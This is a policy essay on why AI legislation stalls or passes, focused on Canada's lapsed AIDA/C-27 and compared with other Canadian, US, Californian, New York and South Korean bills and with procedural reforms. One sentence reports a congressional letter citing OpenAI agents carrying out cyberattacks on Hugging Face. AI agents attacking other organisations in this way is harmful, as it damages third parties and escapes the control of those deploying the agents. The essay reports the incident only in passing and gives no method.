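The committee met on the evening of 17 June. One member called the order "probably the most aggressive programming motion" of five years in Parliament (House of Commons transcript, 2026). Members voted on amendments until well after midnight (Osman, 2026, *Liberals force controversial lawful access bill through the House*).

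Later that morning the House skipped even the short debate. Steven MacKinnon, the government House leader, asked for unanimous consent to treat C-22 as having passed report stage and third reading "on division", meaning that some members disagree but their names aren't recorded. Nobody objected, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #139 of the 45th Parliament, 1st session*. The opposition presumably saw little point in prolonging a debate it was going to lose. The same motion settled several other bills and adjourned the House for the summer.

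Parliament's official record therefore dates the end of the committee's work on C-22, the bill's report stage and its third reading all to 18 June, although the committee had already heard witnesses and begun its clause-by-clause review. The House passed the bill in 98 days, whereas C-27 spent 935 days there and never got out of committee.

The government also overcame a filibuster that month. Ryan Turnbull, who had led for the Liberals on C-27 in committee, told the House of Commons that Conservatives had stalled an economic bill, C-30, for 25 hours in the finance committee. He said one of them had admitted that the real aim was to get concessions on C-22. C-30 passed the House under a programming order too. The House passed 24 bills in that sitting, 19 of them from the government (Murray, Lord and Karadeglija, *The House of Commons is on its summer break*, 2026). The Bloc's House leader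 complained that the Liberals had cut short debate even on "bills that would have passed anyways" (CP24, *MPs pass spending bill, opt to head home for summer break*, 2026).

C-22 is strong evidence that a majority can get a bill past delay in committee. It is weaker evidence about AIDA, because the Liberals had no majority between 2022 and 2025. They would have needed the Bloc or the NDP to support a timetable for C-27, and both had problems with the privacy tribunal. The government could have offered to drop the tribunal in return, but it apparently preferred to keep it and risk the bill, which is the kind of political choice the sceptics have in mind.

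The rush through the Commons also did not make C-22 law quickly. MacKinnon defended it by saying that "every day matters in this place" and that the Senate could start as soon as it returned, according to rdnewsnow's *MPs pass spending bill, opt to head home for summer break* (2026). A Senate committee did not finish its review until 25 November, when it sent the bill back to the full Senate with 11 amendments. The government supported eight of them, by the count in Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026).

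Even leaders with a majority can't always pass the bills they want. After Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, many of them hoped to pass one more party-line spending bill before January. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* that Senate Republicans couldn't agree on a plan, and that House leaders had to cancel a procedural vote on two other bills because 14 of their members were absent. So a bill's failure in the last weeks of a Congress does not show that congressional leaders didn't want it.

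### Vetoes

Some AI bills met open opposition. In California, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. It would also have let the attorney general sue developers whose models caused serious harm. Both houses passed it by about three to one in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it focused on the largest models without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

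Virginia's HB 2094 was closer to the Colorado AI Act and would have regulated AI systems that make important decisions about people. It passed narrowly, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. He said it would burden smaller companies and lead to job losses, and that existing laws already protected people from discrimination.

Neither legislature overrode the veto. California's has not overridden one for more than four decades, and Virginia's sponsors were far short of two-thirds.

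The sceptics can cite both bills as political defeats that no change in the calendar or the committee system would have prevented. The bills also show that counting only vetoes as opposition is misleading. Newsom had to give reasons for rejecting SB 1047, but Lamont killed two Connecticut bills with veto threats alone, and in the record those bills appear to have run out of time. Bauer-Kahan delayed AB 1018 partly to negotiate with Newsom. If every governor had waited for bills to arrive before vetoing them, fewer AI bills would seem to have died from procedure.

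But in each case one person, the governor, stopped a bill that a majority in both houses had voted for. That fits the gatekeeper explanation as well as it fits political choice. The main difference from a committee chair is that a governor has to act openly and can be blamed.

Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, that AI legislation in the next Congress will also have to survive a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Even with 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need 11 Republicans to override Trump if all 100 senators voted. That gives them a reason to negotiate before passing anything. They could instead pass a stricter bill as part of a plan to let Trump veto it and then campaign on the issue.

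### AI bills that passed after earlier failures

Trump has signed at least one law on AI, the Take It Down Act, which had lapsed in the previous Congress. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2024, but the House did not act before that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it, the Senate passed it again in February 2025, and the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it in May, after his wife campaigned for it.

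Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senators whose talks on an AI safety bill stalled in 2026, also sponsored the intimate-images bill. Both bills faced the same 60-vote rule. On intimate images, the senators had an agreed text, White House support and almost no organised opposition in Congress, but on AI safety they lacked at least an agreed text.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a harder test, because it is a broad law like AIDA. Members of the National Assembly introduced a series of AI bills after 2020, and in February 2023 a subcommittee merged seven of them into one. The merged bill went no further and expired with that Assembly's other unfinished business in May 2024. The new Assembly started again. Its science and technology committee merged 19 bills, and the Assembly passed the result on 26 December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present voting in favour.

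Korea's Assembly passed the AI act three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. It had impeached him on 14 December, and it impeached the acting president the day after the vote. Eleven days after the Korean vote, Trudeau announced his resignation and C-27 lapsed. A political crisis evidently doesn't have to stop an AI bill, although Korea's president, unlike Canada's prime minister, could not end the session and wipe out pending bills.

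The Korean act also shared some of AIDA's vagueness, which should have hurt it if a vague text were fatal. It regulates "high-impact" AI and leaves important details to a later decree, but it lists the main fields it covers, such as health care, energy and hiring. The drafters had also dropped a principle of permitting AI products first and regulating them later, which human rights groups had opposed in the 2023 version. The act's requirements for companies are also much lighter than AIDA's. Its largest administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, whereas AIDA's most serious offences could have cost a company 5% of its global revenue. Much of the act supports research, data centres and small companies, so both main parties could present it as industrial policy, and companies had less reason to fight it.

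In California, after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend rules for advanced AI. Their final report, in June 2025, stressed transparency, and Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow it closely. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and liability provisions. Anthropic, one of the companies it would cover, endorsed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Similarly, he vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025, then signed a narrower version that passed in 2026.

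New York's RAISE Act shows another way to make such a deal. The legislature passed it in June 2025 by large majorities. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. In New York, a governor who dislikes part of a bill can sign it on the understanding that legislators will amend it early the next year. Governor Kathy Hochul did this in December, and the agreed changes removed the ban on release, brought the act closer to SB 53 and cut the highest penalty to $3 million.

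The usefulness of this procedure is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the sceptics' view. Newsom had to accept or reject SB 1047 as it stood, so a compromise took another year and another bill. Hochul, by contrast, could bargain over a bill that had already passed. She and the legislature might have reached a deal without this option, but it would probably have taken longer.

All of these broad laws came with concessions on the duties that companies or executives disliked most. AIDA's amendments clarified the act but also added duties for general-purpose systems, and the government never reached a comparable deal with the opposition parties. AB 1018's sponsor made concessions, but they came in the last ten days of a two-year session.

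The sceptics' view risks circular reasoning, because once a bill's fate is known, it is easy to attribute the result to strong or weak support. A fair test has to measure support before the result is known. By that test, the American privacy bill of 2022 and Canada's cybersecurity bill, C-26, look like clear exceptions, because both failed despite broad support. A sceptic can truthfully answer that Pelosi and Trudeau made political choices. But if a single leader's choice always counts as politics, the sceptics' view can't be wrong about any bill that a leader could have saved, and it no longer explains much about why bills fail.

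### Whether support fades while a bill waits

People who blame procedure can reasonably reply that a bill can lose its majority while it waits, so weak support at the end may be a result of the delay. Over time, companies organise against the bill, sponsors lose elections or lose interest, and a text about a fast-moving technology goes out of date.

There is some evidence for this. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. In May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing their models. A licensing bill delayed over those two years would have faced opposition from a prominent former supporter. In Colorado, delay helped critics undo a law that had already passed, because each postponement gave them another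 chance to replace it.

But delay has helped other proposals. Connecticut's bill had the governor's support by its third year, and Wiener got Newsom's signature a year after the veto. Worry about AI also grew in Congress during 2026, so a strict bill that had no chance in 2025 might do better in 2027. The effect of delay seems to depend on events and on how sponsors use the time. Maroney and Wiener used it to reach agreement with their governors, while the C-27 committee never resolved its dispute over the tribunal.

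Support for AIDA is hard to trace because the House voted on it only once. The NDP almost certainly voted for it in 2023, but in December 2024 Masse complained that Parliament had started on AI too early. The party's support may have faded during the delay, or it may have been weaker from the start than the vote suggests, since Masse said he had wanted privacy to come first since 2022.

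## Would Canada's AI act have passed as a separate bill, or without prorogation?

AIDA could have become law in at least three other ways. Trudeau could have kept Parliament sitting in January 2025, the government could have pursued AIDA as a separate bill from 2022 or 2023, or it could have reintroduced C-27 after the 2025 election. Any account of what politicians would have done in each case is a judgement, but the stages, dates and vote counts rule out many possibilities.

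| | No prorogation | AIDA as a separate bill | C-27 after the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages left | Most of clause-by-clause review, report stage, third reading, the whole Senate | Committee onwards, plus second reading if split before April 2023 | Everything, from first reading |
| Time | January to October 2025 at most | 30 months from second reading to October 2025 | Until October 2029 |
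| Votes | Liberals plus the Bloc or the NDP | Liberals plus the Bloc or the NDP | Liberals plus three, and from spring 2026 Liberals alone |
| Main change needed | Opposition parties keep the government in office | The government puts AIDA ahead of privacy | The government still wants AIDA |

### If Parliament had kept sitting

The House was due back on 27 January 2025, and the law set the next election for 20 October. A Canadian election campaign lasts at least 37 days, so Parliament would have been dissolved by mid-September, about when the House returns from its summer break. In practice, C-27 would have had to become law by late June.

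The Senate would have needed part of that time to consider C-27. It later took 70 days over C-8, a less disputed cybersecurity bill. It took more than five months, including a summer break, over the lawful access bill, C-22, which it passed by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December 2026, according to *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026). Even if the Senate had taken only 70 days over C-27, the House would have had to pass the bill by mid-April.

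The industry committee had put the bill on hold until at least February, which left about ten weeks for the rest of clause-by-clause review, report stage and third reading. The committee had considered only 11 amendments in 13 meetings, and about 145 amendments to clause 2 remained. At that pace, clause 2 alone would have taken another 171 meetings. The pace would surely have improved once members settled the tribunal dispute. But even at ten amendments a meeting, clause 2 would have taken about 15 meetings, or most of the ten weeks, before the committee reached AIDA.

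The Liberals held just over 150 of the 338 seats, so they needed the Bloc or the NDP at every step, and they still disagreed with both parties about the tribunal. Without prorogation, the privilege debate over the green technology fund would also have resumed in January, ahead of any report from the committee.

The bigger difficulty is that the government would probably have fallen even without prorogation. The NDP had helped it survive three Conservative no-confidence motions in the autumn of 2024. Then the finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, resigned on 16 December, and four days later the NDP leader, Jagmeet Singh, announced that his party would move no confidence at the next sitting. The Conservatives and the Bloc already wanted an election. If Singh had kept his word, Parliament would probably have been dissolved in February or March, and C-27 would have lapsed then instead.

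Singh might have changed his mind, since he had backed away from an election before and President Trump was threatening heavy tariffs on Canadian goods. But a Parliament that stayed on to deal with tariffs would have had little time for a privacy bill stuck at clause 2. The chance of AIDA becoming law this way was probably below 5%. Dissolution actually came only 76 days after prorogation, so prorogation took very little usable time from C-27.

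### If AIDA had been a separate bill

The government could have tabled two bills in June 2022, or the House could have divided C-27 in 2023, as the Conservatives proposed. A separate AIDA would have had 30 months between second reading in April 2023 and the election due in October 2025. Only the first 17 months would have been much use, because the privilege debate took over the House's business in September 2024.

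A separate AIDA would probably still have gone to the industry committee, which can review only a limited amount at once, so the order of the two bills would have mattered more than the split. Masse and several others who wanted a split wanted the committee to take up the privacy bill first. AIDA would then have waited while the committee dealt with the same tribunal dispute, and it would have lapsed on the same day, perhaps without a hearing.

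AIDA could have become law by December 2024 if the government had put it first. Champagne sent the committee his new text on 28 November 2023, so hearings on it could hardly have ended much before February 2024, when the actual hearings ended. The committee then held ten clause-by-clause meetings in April and May. If it had spent all ten on AIDA, the House might have passed the bill in June, and the Senate, which the privilege debate did not affect, could have taken it up in the autumn.

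That schedule would have worked only if the Senate had passed AIDA without amendments. Any amendment would have sent the bill back to the House, which was debating almost nothing but the green technology fund. Another bill, C-26, got stuck in the House after the Senate amended it.

AIDA also needed votes. The Bloc and the NDP had almost certainly both supported it at second reading, which is the best evidence that it could have found a majority. But the bill they supported did not yet define its main term. By 2024 unions wanted AIDA rewritten, and the NDP, which has close ties to organised labour, would have found it awkward to ignore them. The government could have gone further than Champagne's amendments and offered an AI regulator independent of the industry minister, one of the changes critics most wanted.

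As a separate bill with priority, AIDA would have had perhaps a one in four chance of passing. This is a guess, and someone who thinks the NDP would have accepted the November 2023 text could reasonably go higher. If the privacy bill had been given priority instead, AIDA's chances would not have been much better than the real bill's.

Tabling a complete text would have helped AIDA more than making it a separate bill. Champagne's list of high-impact uses and his rules for general-purpose systems reached the committee 17 months after he tabled the bill. If he had included at least the list from the start, the committee could have begun hearings on something close to the final version, and members would have had one less reason to distrust the process.

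### Why C-27 could not resume after the election

A bill can be reinstated only between sessions of the same Parliament, because members of a newly elected House are not bound by how their predecessors voted. The old Parliament never voted on reinstating C-27 because it was dissolved on 23 March 2025, the day before its new session was due to open.

Few people expected the bill to return soon anyway. In a bulletin on the January prorogation, Blakes (2025) saw no sign that the government would quickly reintroduce the lapsed digital bills, especially with an election expected that year.

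A bill that has to start again from first reading can pass quickly if nobody objects. A bill to ban conversion therapy lapsed in the Senate when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. The government introduced a stricter version on 29 November, the House passed it two days later by unanimous consent, and it became law on 8 December. A government could not have expected C-27 to pass this way, because the Conservatives had opposed it from the start.

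But it did not need unanimous consent. AIDA's best opportunity came after the April 2025 election, when the Liberals won 169 of 343 seats, three short of a majority, and had until October 2029 to pass their bills. From spring 2026 they had a majority. If the government had reintroduced AIDA in June 2025 and pushed it as hard as it pushed C-22, the House would probably have passed it by now, though the Senate might still have been a problem, as it was for C-22.

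### The cybersecurity bill that returned

Bill C-26, which would have set security duties for companies in telecommunications, finance, energy and transport, shows what a government can do when it wants to revive a lapsed bill. The Senate passed it in December 2024 with an amendment to fix a drafting error, and the House only had to agree to the change before the bill could become law. But the House was deadlocked and had not agreed when the session ended in January 2025.

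The government introduced a successor, C-8, on 18 June 2025, 23 days after the new Parliament opened. It was substantially similar to its predecessor, according to Eloïse Gratton's *Canada's Bill C-8* (2026). The House passed it on 26 March 2026 and the Senate on 4 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2026). It was enacted on 15 June, according to the official text, Justice Canada's *An Act respecting cyber security* (2026). Gratton gives 16 June, the day the government announced it (Government of Canada (2026)). The act's main provisions will take effect only when the cabinet orders it.

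Prorogation did harm here. A bill that needed only one more House vote took another 525 days to become law, even though every party had accepted the need for it. The extra time was of some use, because members made substantive changes on the second attempt. They also required a minister to review the law within five years, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-8 passes House of Commons following substantive amendments and Speaker's ruling* (2026).

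C-8 is a better guide than C-27 to the effect of a lapse. If the government still wants the bill, a lapse delays it, sometimes for a long time. The comparison with AIDA has an obvious weakness, since C-26 was finished and widely supported while AIDA was neither. It would have been unreasonable to expect AIDA back in 23 days, but the government has now had 18 months and could at least have introduced a revised version.

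### The turn away from a general AI act

In May 2025 Mark Carney, who had replaced Trudeau as prime minister, appointed Evan Solomon to the new post of Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. The next month Solomon said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on making sure the economy benefited from AI. He planned to rethink AIDA rather than reintroduce it unchanged.

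The government published a national strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026, after a task force and a public consultation in the autumn of 2025. A strategy places no legal duties on companies, so any new duties have to come from legislation. Lawyers at Bennett Jones describe the new privacy bill, C-36, as partly a way to carry out the strategy (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, 2026). Gowling WLG reported that Solomon presented privacy as a foundation for responsible AI and public trust when he tabled the bill.

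The government's choices in 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence of what it wanted then, but weaker evidence of how much the Liberals cared about AIDA in 2023. Champagne spent two and a half years on the bill and told the committee that passing it was pivotal. By 2025 the prime minister and the minister had changed, and American pressure on foreign digital rules was much stronger. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 during trade talks with the Trump administration, and a broad AI act might have caused a similar dispute.

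The lapse may also have made it easier for Solomon to change course. If AIDA had become law in 2024, he would have needed a majority to repeal it, and critics would have asked which protections he was removing. Because it lapsed, he only had to leave it out of his plans. In Colorado, by contrast, the governor and businesses needed two rounds of legislation to delay and then replace an AI law they disliked. So a procedural accident in January 2025 could have had a lasting effect on Canadian policy, even if AIDA was unlikely to pass that year.

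### The online safety and privacy bills

The government tabled two digital bills in June 2026 that share a regulator. One of them, C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, succeeds the online safety half of C-63. It would bar children under 16 from having social media accounts, except on services that obtained an exemption. It would also create a Digital Safety Commission, the same name as the regulator in C-63. The commission would oversee safety measures on AI chatbots as well as social media, according to *MP Vince Gasparro leads roundtable on Bill C-34* (Ahmed, 2026).

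C-36, which Solomon tabled on 15 June, would replace the privacy rules in PIPEDA. It would also make the commission responsible for privacy and rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission (DLA Piper, 2026). One of its five members would be the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. The commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, the same as in C-27's privacy act. But C-36 has no tribunal. The government dropped the tribunal after letting C-27 stall over it for months, which suggests that it could have made the same concession in 2024.

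C-36 does contain rules on automated decisions. Companies would have to be open about systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions about people. People could ask for an explanation of any decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Gittens and colleagues advise companies that use AI for hiring, credit or pricing to be ready to explain what their tools do and which personal information they use.

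These rules come from the privacy half of C-27, which would have given people a similar right to an explanation, and not from AIDA. C-36 contains no AI legislation like AIDA, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.

Under C-36, a job applicant rejected by a bank's ranking software could probably ask how the software had reached that result. Under the amended AIDA, the bank and the software's developer would also have had duties before anyone was rejected, such as assessing the risk of biased output, taking measures against it and checking that those measures worked. An explanation helps the applicant who asks for it, but it would not necessarily reveal that the software had ranked thousands of other people unfairly.

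C-36 also omits most of AIDA's other provisions, such as the tests for general-purpose systems, the incident reports, the AI commissioner's audits and the criminal offence for dangerous systems.

For general-purpose systems, the nearest federal equivalent has been a voluntary code that the government published in September 2023, which binds only companies that sign it. C-34 could provide some of the missing rules for chatbots, particularly where children use them. But a chatbot safety rule would not apply to software that ranks job applicants or decides on loans.

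| Lapsed in January 2025 | Successor | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C-26, cybersecurity | C-8, tabled June 2025 | Law since 15 June 2026 |
| C-63, online safety rules | C-34, tabled June 2026 | Hearings in a House committee |
| C-27, privacy acts | C-36, tabled June 2026 | At second reading in the House when last recorded, in July |
| C-27, AIDA | No direct counterpart in C-34 or C-36 | None |

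C-34 is moving faster than C-27 did. The House debated it over three days in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Several possible changes had come up in the hearings by the time Marc Miller, the minister responsible for C-34, appeared on 1 December. Geist testified the same day and focused on the ban, online hate and how much the bill leaves to regulations (Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). One Liberal member had defended leaving so much to regulations, claiming that a bill that settled everything would run to 1,500 pages. AIDA's critics had also complained about how much it left to regulations, but that complaint has not stopped C-34 from advancing.

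C-36's progress is less clear. Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) listed no second-reading debate as of late July, and the House did not return until 21 September. The House may have debated the bill in the autumn, but it is very unlikely to have passed it.

### Whether the split helped privacy reform

Privacy legislation has not moved quickly so far since AIDA's demise, which suggests that AIDA was not the main thing holding it back. C-27 appeared 206 days after its Parliament opened, and C-36 took 385 days. The government already had a privacy text, 21 meetings of testimony and a good idea of what the opposition disliked. Nothing about AI rules prevented it from tabling a revised privacy act in the summer of 2025, when it tabled C-8.

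The government's defenders can fairly say it used the year to design a broader bill. According to Gittens and colleagues, C-36 addresses surveillance pricing, where a company uses personal data to decide what to charge someone, and makes companies assess privacy risks before sending personal information abroad. C-36 may also move quickly once a committee takes it up, but much of the credit for that should go to the Liberal majority. C-22 was at least as contentious and passed the House in 98 days, so quick passage of the privacy bill in 2027 would be little evidence of the effect of leaving AI out.

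As drafted, the privacy bill, C-36, relies on the commission that C-34 would create, so a long delay to C-34 would cause problems for C-36 too. The two subjects that the government separated from AI are therefore still tied together, though it could fix this by amending C-36 to set up the regulator itself.

The argument over who should enforce privacy law has returned too. In 2024, opposition members feared that a tribunal would overrule the Privacy Commissioner. Under C-36, the commissioner would no longer oversee private-sector privacy at all. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* (2026) objects that the new commission would report to Solomon, who is also supposed to attract AI investment. Critics of AIDA made much the same objection about Champagne. Some experts praise the plan for a shared regulator and others worry about it, according to Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital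 regulator would work* (2026).

Even if Parliament passed C-36 quickly, the law would not take effect soon. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites Geist's estimate that it will take effect only around 2030, about ten years after the first attempt, C-11. The shared regulator may account for part of the delay. A Conservative member told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to be ready to regulate.

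### Whether AI rules lost their vehicle

Leaving AI out of the privacy bill had a clearer effect on AI rules. Despite its faults, C-27 contained a list of duties for AI companies that a committee could amend. Members cannot easily add such duties to C-36, because amendments beyond a bill's scope are out of order after second reading. They might be able to strengthen the right to an explanation, or require companies to check automated decisions for bias when those decisions use personal information. A duty to test general-purpose models before release would almost certainly be out of order.

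People who want AIDA's other duties enacted need a new bill. A private member could introduce one, but it would get little debating time and probably need the government's support to pass. Solomon therefore has more influence over AI rules than Champagne had in 2024, when the government had to bargain with at least one opposition party.

But a majority government doesn't need a privacy bill to pass AI rules. It can table an AI act on any sitting day and get it through the House within months, as happened with C-22. The lack of a bill to attach AI rules to is therefore mostly due to the government's priorities. The argument for bundling would be stronger if Solomon wanted a general AI act and could not find time for one.

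Parliament is still discussing AI regulation. Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, listed it in October among the digital issues under debate, alongside lawful access, social media and privacy. The chatbot rules in C-34 could also be a starting point for broader rules, since they would give a federal regulator staff and experience in AI. But that regulator does not exist yet, and its first job would be protecting children online.

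## Whether lapsing protects the public or fails it, and how the rules could change

Canada has had no general AI bill before Parliament since AIDA lapsed in January 2025. People who want legal duties for AI companies consider the almost two years since then lost, while those who thought AIDA was a bad bill think the lapse spared Canada a law it would soon have had to repair. Which side is right depends a good deal on what follows a lapse, and that has varied from bill to bill.

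### What a lapse costs

Ten members of the US House urged House leaders to act quickly in a letter on 16 September 2026. OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the members wanted Congress to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". They wrote that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan bills, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Saxena counted 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, so the letter's count probably covers the whole Congress. Any of those bills not enacted by 3 January will lapse, and its supporters will have to take it through committee again.

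Some of a committee's work survives when a bill lapses. The testimony on C-27 is still on the public record, and officials could draw on it when they wrote the new privacy bill. But the committee's votes no longer have any effect.

It is harder to say how much protection Canadians lost. Even if AIDA had become law in late 2024, the cabinet would still have had to write the regulations. In *Why the government should hit the regenerate button on its AI bill*, Geist (2023) expected that to take years. Many of AIDA's duties might not have applied to companies until 2026 or 2027. So the loss was probably small at first, but it grows while Canada has no replacement. Liauw and Krishnamurthy found AIDA badly lacking but still described a "regulatory vacuum" in Canada.

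When a bundled bill lapses, its better parts are lost with it. An IAPP column called the end of C-27's privacy act "a disappointment, to be sure", because the existing law is antiquated and cumbersome.

### What a fresh start can fix

The same column also made the most common argument for letting C-27 lapse, that it was out of date. Legislators might have written it differently if they had seen ChatGPT first. By April 2023 Geist wanted the government to start AIDA over.

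Age alone is a weak reason to discard a bill, because a committee can update it, as Champagne's amendments would have done for chatbots. But a committee can't fix some defects. In March 2025 the law firm McInnes Cooper, writing on Mondaq, drew five lessons from AIDA. One was that an AI law should bind the government as well as companies, since people can't take their business to another government. Adding the whole federal government to a private-sector bill would probably have gone beyond the principle that the House approved at second reading, so that change needed a new bill. The firm also wanted lighter rules for research and development, but Champagne's amendments already covered much of that.

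A minister can withdraw a bill and start again without waiting for it to lapse. Andrew Clement told the industry committee in early 2024 that the government should do this, with proper public consultation, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law is like a race car without an engine* (2024). The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* reported that Scassa saw "no prize" for being the first country with an AI law. Champagne continued with the bill, and its lapse gave these critics the fresh start they had asked for.

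Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber had told The Logic that Ottawa should drop AIDA and write a law that also dealt with AI monopolies and workers' rights. AIDA's lapse did not bring them a new bill. Afterwards, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) wrote in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that a series of missed opportunities "so delayed the Act that it died". The government consulted the public in the autumn of 2025, but about its AI strategy rather than a new bill.

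South Korea fared better. Its new Assembly revised the lapsed AI bill and passed it within seven months. Canada's cybersecurity bill also came back with changes, and in both cases the people in power still wanted the law.

The legal scholar Weill (2016) defends lapse more generally in *Resurrecting Legislation*. She argues that elections should decide what a legislature works on, and that leftover bills burden new members with their predecessors' agenda. New members also don't get an equal vote on those bills. If C-27 had survived the 2025 election, members first elected that year would have missed the second reading vote, which the House held in 2023.

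Weill's argument rests on democratic principle and a comparison of constitutions, and it is most convincing when voters had a bill's subject in mind at the election. AI mattered to many American voters in 2026, which is a good reason to let the new Congress choose its own AI bills. Canada's 2025 election was largely about Trump's tariffs, and its result gave no clear indication of what voters wanted on AI. Her argument also doesn't justify letting bills lapse at prorogation, because the same members come back.

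### Automatic carry-over after an election

Under automatic carry-over, a new legislature takes up each pending bill where the old one left it. Weill names the European Parliament, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Israel as exceptions to the usual rule that bills lapse. Dutch and EU bills can remain pending for years or even decades, according to Point of Order's *Legislative Discontinuity* (2018). By then the sponsor may have left, leaving nobody who can formally withdraw the bill.

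Israel's parliament, the Knesset, adopted carry-over in the 1960s. Supporters saw the Knesset as a continuing body, like a corporation, while opponents thought each parliament should start afresh. Old bills carry over only if the government announces that it wants to continue them. In 2019 a new Knesset voted to disband after about a month, before the government had made the announcement, which put hundreds of bills at risk, according to The Jerusalem Post's *As Knesset disperses hundreds of laws are left hanging*. Weill objects that carry-over moves power from the legislature to the government, and the Israeli system shows how that can happen.

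Under a carry-over rule, Lord Holmes's first AI bill would have gone to the House of Commons elected in July 2024 with its Lords stages complete. It would probably have stalled there instead of lapsing, because it would still have needed debating time from a Labour government that gave none to his second bill.

The 11 House bills in Congress would gain more, because Democratic leaders could bring them to the floor in January without new markups. But new members would start from texts that Republican-controlled committees had approved. Bills with no prospects would also pile up, and sponsors might feel less pressure to force a vote, as with California's AB 1018. A time limit, like the one Britain sets on carrying bills over between sessions, would reduce both of these last two problems.

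### Limits on prorogation

A smaller change would let Canadian government bills survive prorogation but not an election, as private members' bills from the Commons already do. The present rule dates from a time when monarchs controlled parliament's sittings. According to Point of Order, Henry VIII kept one favourable parliament for seven years by proroguing it between sessions. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute counted 12 Canadian prorogations since the 1984 election, an average of one per Parliament, so the change would save governments a fair amount of repeated work. It would have little downside, because ministers could ignore any old bill they no longer wanted. But C-27 would still have died when Parliament was dissolved in March 2025.

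Other reformers want to restrict the prime minister's power to prorogue. In *Should the government be able to suspend parliament*, the political scientists Schleiter and Fleming compared Britain's rules with those of 26 other European democracies. In the great majority of them, either the Speaker or a majority of members can call a sitting, and in many a minority can too. Once Britain's Parliament is prorogued, only the government can bring it back early, and Canada's rules are very similar. The paper compares formal rules, so it doesn't show whether more bills pass where members control the calendar. Research on the Australian states found that governments are much more likely to prorogue for partisan reasons in certain circumstances, and the Canadian cases mostly fit the same pattern.

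Schleiter and Fleming suggest either letting members prorogue and recall parliament themselves or setting legal limits on a prorogation's length or purpose. They note that fixed limits would give future members less flexibility to judge each case. The political scientist Andrew Heard proposed to Canadian members that prorogation require the House's consent, a version of the first idea, according to openparliament.ca. New Zealand has abolished prorogation and India has put it on a statutory basis, according to the Oxford Law Faculty.

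Canada's reform was much weaker. Parliamentum's *The Politics of Prorogation in Canada* (2017) describes the Trudeau government's decision that year to push through new House rules on prorogation. The rules make a government explain afterwards why it prorogued Parliament, and they did not deter Trudeau from doing so in 2025.

A consent rule probably would have stopped him, but C-27 would then most likely have lapsed at an early election. The rule would also make little difference under a majority government, because its members would normally consent. In a minority parliament, it would remove one of the government's ways out of a deadlock like the one over the green technology fund.

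### Mandatory division of omnibus bills

The Speaker of Canada's House of Commons can already separate the votes on an omnibus bill. A stronger rule would require the Speaker to split the bill into several, each with its own debate and committee stage. Most American state constitutions limit a bill to one subject, although courts often interpret "subject" broadly.

Israel's Supreme Court used another kind of check in 2017, when it struck down a tax on people who owned three or more homes because the Knesset had passed it through a deficient process. The tax was part of a large omnibus law. I-CONnect's *In Wake of Controversial Enactment Process of Trump's Tax Bill* lists poor drafting and too little time for deliberation among the usual faults of such laws. However, a court that looks at the process might still allow a very broad bill if members had enough time to study it.

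Mandatory division would have split C-27 only under a strict test. A rule against bills with no common theme would have left it whole, because the Speaker found in 2022 that its parts shared a theme. A rule separating any parts that could work without the others would have made AIDA its own bill, but the industry committee could still have taken the privacy bill first.

Strict division can also break up a package that helps AI rules pass, such as Connecticut's successful 2026 bill. Under a strict rule, Maroney might have needed several bills, and each could have been delayed in the last week of the session.

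### Discharge petitions

None of these changes would help a bill that a committee chair or party leader refuses to move. In the US House, members can try a discharge petition. Once 218 have signed, the motion waits on a calendar for seven legislative days, usually the days the House meets. The House then debates it for 20 minutes and votes, except in the last six days of a session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2019).

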